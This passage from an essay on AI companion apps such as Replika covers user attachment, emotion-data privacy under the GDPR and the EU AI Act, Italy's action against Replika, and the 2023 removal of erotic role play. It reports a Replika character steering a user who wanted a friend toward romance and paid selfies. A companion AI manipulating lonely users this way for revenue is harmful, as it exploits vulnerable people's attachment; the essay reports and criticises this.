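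Estimates of how common these relationships are vary with what is counted. Szczuka cites two American surveys, each with 3,000 to 5,000 participants, in which 16 and 18 percent of singles had at least tried using AI as a romantic partner. She suspects that others did not admit it. Doering estimates that a few percent of the population have had a love relationship with a companion. Both may be right, because trying an app once is much easier than staying with it.

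### Supplement, replacement or change

Weber-Guskar sees AI companions as a supplement to human relationships, within limits that she explained most clearly in a lecture in Passau on 20 September 2024. According to the University of Passau's report on the lecture, problems arise when people make the chatbot their constant companion. Reality and fiction then blur, and users risk losing touch with reality. Her remedy is the new emotional repertoire, which would let users treat the chatbot as a real conversation partner, but one without a mind or feelings. She thinks the pensioner who discusses the Bible with an AI pastor has managed this.

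The pensioner is a convincing example, but he both understands what the machine is and limits his use of it, so it is hard to say which protects him. Djufril's and Koch's conversations with users suggest that understanding may not be enough. All of Djufril's respondents knew that their Replikas were chatbots, yet they treated them like people with hobbies and challenges of their own. Koch says that the great majority of the people he met knew this too, and some of them work with AI. Losing touch with reality seems rare in these groups if it means holding false beliefs, but it may be common if it means living as though the chatbot were a person, in which case telling users the facts again will not help much.

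Limiting the time people spend with chatbots could do more. In Martin's *Systemcrush*, an article in the magazine fluter, the machine ethicist Oliver Bendel does not condemn relationships with chatbots, but he fears that people could neglect real ones. He finds it problematic to spend eight or ten hours a day with an artefact "behind which there is nothing". The article's other expert is Nils Köbis, who studies how people and intelligent machines behave. Martin does not quote Weber-Guskar, although Bendel's worry is close to her own about the constant companion.

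An AI companion can change a human relationship without replacing it. Koch told Reinboth about a man who had been married to his husband for ten years and had no interest in a romance with an AI. He began a role-playing game set in the criminal underworld, and after a few days with a virtual Mafia bodyguard his heart was pounding. He panicked, felt unfaithful and did not dare to tell his husband. The marriage continued, so the chatbot was a supplement to it. Weber-Guskar's claim that one relationship does not prevent another is true of this man, but it does not account for his distress or the secret that the chatbot brought into the marriage.

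Companions might also change what people expect of each other. Martin asks whether users who get used to a perfect artificial partner will still like anyone in real life, or will forget that others have needs. Doering, by contrast, asks whether it would be so bad if an attentive chatbot led people to demand more of real partners. That depends on what they demand. A companion can teach users the reasonable expectation that a partner will listen, but also the unreasonable one that he will never be tired or disagree.

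Koch's experience suggests that some users will lose interest. In chrismon's *KI als Freund* (8 September 2026), he recalls using Replika to create a friend called Ben, a café owner. He found Ben an exceptionally good listener, but Ben never told him anything new and never criticised or questioned what he said. When Koch stays away for months, Ben greets him kindly and asks whether he slept well, whereas a real friend would complain. Djufril's respondents may value the qualities that bored Koch. Djufril compares their Replikas to pets, which also have no agenda and which some people find less judgemental and selfish than other humans. Koch is married and created Ben for his research, so he was perhaps unlikely to need him much.

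The researchers differ somewhat about the future of relationships with AI. Djufril expects them to become more common, depending partly on how widespread loneliness is in a society. Szczuka expects a limited increase. She sees no reason to fear that everyone will be with an AI in five years, and thinks people who fear this forget how unique human beings are. Doering thinks most people will use companions selectively and fit them into their lives, as they have done with television characters and other media figures for decades.

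In an extract from his book, Koch writes, much in Weber-Guskar's spirit, that we must decide as a society whether this artificial closeness connects or isolates us. But this is partly a question of fact. A society can use rules and design to influence whether companions isolate their users, but it cannot settle the question by a decision.

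## Regulation and the responsibility of companies that design companions

Weber-Guskar thinks people should decide how emotional AI changes their lives. In her book's introduction on the bpb website, she writes that some applications can stay entirely private, so using them can be a matter of personal preference. She argues that citizens of a democracy should debate and vote on applications that operate in public places, instead of leaving them to a few large companies and their profit interests.

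AI companions are hard to place in this scheme. A billboard that analyses faces affects passers-by who never agreed to it, whereas Lydia downloaded Replika herself and uses it at home, so her use seems private. But Luka decides for all its users what the program remembers, how it flirts and when it prompts them to pay. One could therefore treat the use of a companion as private and its design as public, much as people choose their own cars but the state sets standards for the brakes. This goes a step beyond Weber-Guskar's distinction, though one of her remarks supports it. Personal preference is a weaker justification when people don't understand what they are choosing, and she doubts that all users fully understand what they are getting into, or what it may do to their relationship with themselves and their life with others.

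In her introduction, she also makes a general call for society to clarify the potential for manipulation and reduce it as far as possible. No known interview, broadcast or newspaper article contains a specific demand from her about disclosure, manipulation, minors, data or dependence. She may have made such demands in person. In November 2019, for example, she discussed the ethics of digital transformation at Harvard Law School on a panel with Germany's Federal President, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, but Ruhr-Universität Bochum lists only the title.

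Her academic work gives some indication of how she would argue. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, she held in a 2021 book chapter that extensive advertising, persuasion and the use of personal data do not in themselves violate human dignity. An objection to a companion's sales methods would then need another basis, such as autonomy or privacy, and she has a detailed position on privacy.

### Emotion data and European privacy law

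The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, covers information about any identified or identifiable person. Companies may process ordinary personal data, such as a person's route to work, if they follow principles including transparency and data minimisation. The GDPR bans the processing of "special categories" of data, which include health, sexual orientation, religious beliefs and political opinions, unless an exception applies, generally the person's explicit consent. Emotions are not among these categories, but in *Digital Emotion Detection, Privacy, and the Law* (2025), Leonhard Menges, a philosopher at the University of Salzburg, and Weber-Guskar argue that there are strong moral reasons to add them.

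Their proposal concerns emotion data that can be traced to a person. They think anonymous data needs no special protection, for example when a camera in a billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London registers that a passer-by is angry without recording whose face it is.

They argue first that some emotions are part of what the law already protects. Persistent low mood is part of depression, and a consistent fear of one candidate's posters is, on a plausible understanding, part of a political opinion. It would be arbitrary to protect the information that a patient has had a stroke but not the information that too little blood is reaching her brain. It would be just as arbitrary to protect a diagnosis of depression but not information about the low mood that is part of it.

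Their second argument starts from the reasons for protecting information about health or religion. People have an interest in avoiding unjust discrimination, and in shaping their relationships by choosing whom to tell what. Someone may tell a friend that she feels disgust when she visits her sick grandparents, and that she is ashamed of it, but not tell her colleagues. Both interests also apply to information about emotions, so it should have the same protection.

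One could object that this argument applies too widely, because almost any fact can be used to discriminate against someone. A dictatorship could persecute people for cycling to university, for example. Menges and Weber-Guskar reply that the likelihood matters, and that nobody in today's EU is likely to suffer for riding a bicycle. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes their argument depend partly on how likely others are to misuse emotion data. They describe plausible ways this could happen but give no figures on how often it does.

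The paper deals with cameras that read faces, so applying it to AI companions is an inference. In some respects, the case for protection is stronger for companions. Replika's estimate of Lydia's mood is tied to an account with a long personal history, so it is hard to call anonymous. Lydia also tells Replika what her emotions are about. Menges and Weber-Guskar stress that face-reading systems cannot detect this, and a camera registers at most that someone is sad.

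If a user writes that she has depression, the GDPR treats this as health data, which is one of its special categories. But there is a gap for moods that software infers from the way she writes. According to *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2023), emotion data obtained by analysing the sentiment of a text does not count as special-category data.

Closing the gap might change little for Lydia, however, because Luka could ask for her explicit consent when she signs up. The anthropologist Celik (2024) interviewed Replika users as a fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. In *The Innovation of Loneliness*, he reports that he first wondered why they gave up their data so readily, and came to see a profound need for human interaction behind it. People with such a need will probably consent. A limit on how the company may use data about their moods would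 protect them better, for example a rule against timing subscription offers to evenings when they feel low. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar warn that insight into people's emotional states makes it easier to manipulate what they do, directly or through their feelings and opinions.

### The AI Act and the Italian case

Menges and Weber-Guskar write that their reasoning also supports the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition and could help to extend it. The ban covers only some uses of emotion recognition. The Act, in force since August 2024, contains several rules relevant to AI companions, which apply from different dates.

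| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from | Relevance to AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques, and on exploiting weaknesses that stem from age, disability or social or economic situation | 2 February 2025 | Covers companions, but only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions | 2 February 2025 | Does not cover private use at home |
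| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 | Covers companions |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them | 2 August 2026 | Matters if the app analyses a voice or face |
| Stricter duties for emotion recognition as a high-risk use | 2 December 2027 | Matters if the app analyses a voice or face |

An amendment postponed the last date, as the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

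The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A companion that infers sadness from typed words falls outside this definition. Replika's users have mostly given it text, so the Act and the GDPR leave much the same gap.

The ban's limits make some sense on Menges and Weber-Guskar's own principles. Explicit consent can justify using sensitive data, and Lydia can delete the app, but an employee or a pupil can rarely refuse freely. PYMNTS summarises a paper in which the legal scholar Georgios Bouchagiar argues that the Act's rules on emotion recognition protect people less than the European Parliament originally wanted. He is mainly concerned with police who use AI to infer emotions that no human observer could see.

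For AI companions, the ban on manipulation may turn out to be more important. A columnist for the British magazine UnHerd tried the free version of Replika in March 2023 with a character called Kai. Within five minutes, Kai was offering selfies for a price and describing their "strong physical connection". She had asked for a friend, but Kai kept trying to turn the friendship into something more. This is one hostile account of an old version, but it illustrates the difficulty of applying the ban. The pressure is plainly commercial, yet an unwanted subscription is unlikely to count as significant harm. It is also unclear whether loneliness counts as a "social situation" under the Act.

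The duty of disclosure is easier to apply and probably achieves less. Kuyda says Replika already tells users it is an AI, and the committed users whom Djufril questioned all knew this. The duty will help people who do not realize they are talking to a chatbot, for example on a dating site, but it does little for those who know and are attached anyway.

Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika without waiting for the AI Act. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the company five million euros (Rödder gives the sum in dollars) for breaches of the GDPR. Kuyda told Rödder that the company had resolved the matter and that it was mainly about "simple things" such as whether Replika had an age gate. The app has had one since 2023.

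Replika had operated for more than five years without an adequate age gate, although such a gate may be simple. The new gate is modest, since users state their age without proving it.

### Industry standards or legislation

Kuyda does not want legislators to regulate AI companions. In the same October 2025 interview, she said that better standards should come from within the industry, developed with researchers and through practice. "What can regulation really do? It can ban things," she said, adding that one would then have to ban pornography and video games first. She compares a companion to a knife, which one can use to kill somebody or to make a salad for a friend, and says that filters for suicide, self-harm and hate speech have to exist. Asked whether she was leaving too much to users, she said that the apps' founders are responsible.

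Kuyda's best argument concerns age checks. Rödder suggested that users should show an identity document, as they do when they open a bank account. Kuyda replied that the company would then have to store extremely sensitive conversations together with a government ID. This would be a real loss of privacy, though a separate service could check the document and tell Luka only that the user is an adult. Her argument is also hard to reconcile with the company's testing of a version of Replika that had access to users' email, calendars, chats and purchases. Kuyda presented this access as an advantage, on the grounds that no human being knows so much about anyone.

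Regulation can do more than ban things, contrary to her claim. The Italian authority's action led to an age gate, and the AI Act requires disclosure. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Kuyda wants such safeguards too, so the disagreement is partly about who should enforce them.

Another weakness of relying on founders is that they can leave. Replika's founder stepped down as its head in early 2025 to start another company, though she stayed on as an adviser. Even if she is sincere about her responsibility, her intentions do not bind Dmytro Klochko, who now runs Replika, or whoever comes after him.

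Celik argues that companies make money from loneliness and would lose revenue if their users became less lonely. He quotes the design agency that worked on Replika's strategy, which identified a "core niche of lonely adults struggling with mental health issues" and saw various ways to monetise it. The quotation shows how the agency thought about the market, but it does not prove that Luka keeps anyone lonely on purpose, and a company can also lose customers if its product makes them miserable. Still, a company that helped users manage without its product would lose subscriptions, and an industry standard is unlikely to require companies to do this.

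Szczuka told the news agency dpa, in a report carried by stol.it, that ethical AI costs companies a great deal and brings them no benefit unless regulation pushes them towards it. She sees a great need for political regulation and is working with an interdisciplinary team to put the subject on the political agenda. She opposes a ban, which she thinks would not help, and wants companies to moderate their systems better and train them under the supervision of professionals. She also calls the protection of minors a major problem.

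Her position is close to what one would expect of Weber-Guskar, who defends some attachments to chatbots but does not trust profit interests to shape the technology. It is also more specific than anything on record from Weber-Guskar. For instance, a legislator could require supervised training and an authority could inspect it, although someone would have to decide which professionals supervise and what they should look for.

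In the same report, Djufril stresses how much these relationships depend on technology companies' decisions. If a company closes, he says, people lose the companion they are attached to.

### The removal of erotic chat in 2023

Replika's users had already experienced something similar. In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role play from the program. UnHerd recounts that Travis Butterworth, who thought of his Replika, Lily Rose, as his wife, was devastated and called her "a shell of her former self". In late March Luka restored the function for people who had joined before February, and Butterworth was overjoyed.

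Nobody knows how common the reported mental health crises were, and those who complained were probably among the most attached. Kuyda told Rödder that, as far as the company knows, only a few people use Replika for romance, while UnHerd cites a report that about 60 percent of users include a "romantic element". The figures may come from different years and cover different degrees of romance. Even on Kuyda's account, one product decision changed many people's partners overnight without giving them a say.

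The episode complicates Weber-Guskar's contrast between a human friend, who could end the relationship, and a chatbot, which gives steady attention. Replika cannot leave its user, but Luka can withdraw it or change its character for reasons that have nothing to do with the user. Unlike someone whose spouse leaves, the user cannot ask the companion for the reason.

Companies can have good reason to change a companion. The Italian order came in the same month as the removal. Whether or not it influenced Luka, a regulator could one day demand such a change, perhaps to protect minors. The reason would be better, but users would suffer the same loss. A rule could require companies to give notice, explain the change and give users time to adjust or save their conversations. Neither Djufril nor Szczuka proposes this in the dpa report, but it would address the dependence that worries them both.

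### Companions that feel

Butterworth said it broke his heart that Lily Rose knew what had happened to her. But Lily Rose was a language program and did not know. If she had known, Luka would have wronged her as well as him.

This is why Weber-Guskar told the pupils who questioned her in 2020 that nobody should try to build a conscious machine. Such a machine could suffer, and it would have wishes that others could frustrate. People already often fail to give humans and animals the moral consideration they deserve, so she sees no reason to create new beings who would deserve it too.

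The pupils also asked whether one may switch off a machine like the robot in *Ex Machina*. Weber-Guskar answered that ending a system's functions is not in itself a moral problem, but that it is killing if the system is alive. Killing is a moral problem when the being can feel, more serious when it has wishes about its own future, and more serious still when it can tell good from evil and demand reasons from others. By this scale, deleting a companion that felt and hoped to see its user again tomorrow would be close to killing a person, while deleting today's Replika wrongs nobody except perhaps its user.

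Her worry about losing machines for dirty and dangerous work applies less well to companions. Their work is conversation, which is neither dirty nor dangerous, and a machine might enjoy it. But even if the machine were content, it would be hard to defend a company that had built a being to please whoever pays and given it no way to leave.

Tuschling and Weber-Guskar criticise advertising that presents machines as feeling beings, such as the companion app Nomi's promise of a companion with "a soul". For now the promise is false, and it encourages the confusion that Weber-Guskar's new emotional repertoire should help people avoid.

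If chatbots ever became subjects, Misselhorn could no longer object that the relationship lacks mutuality. But Weber-Guskar's defence of Replika would also fail, because it relies on the claim that nobody can exploit a program to which nothing matters. She can accept Lydia's evenings with Replika partly because only Lydia has anything to lose.
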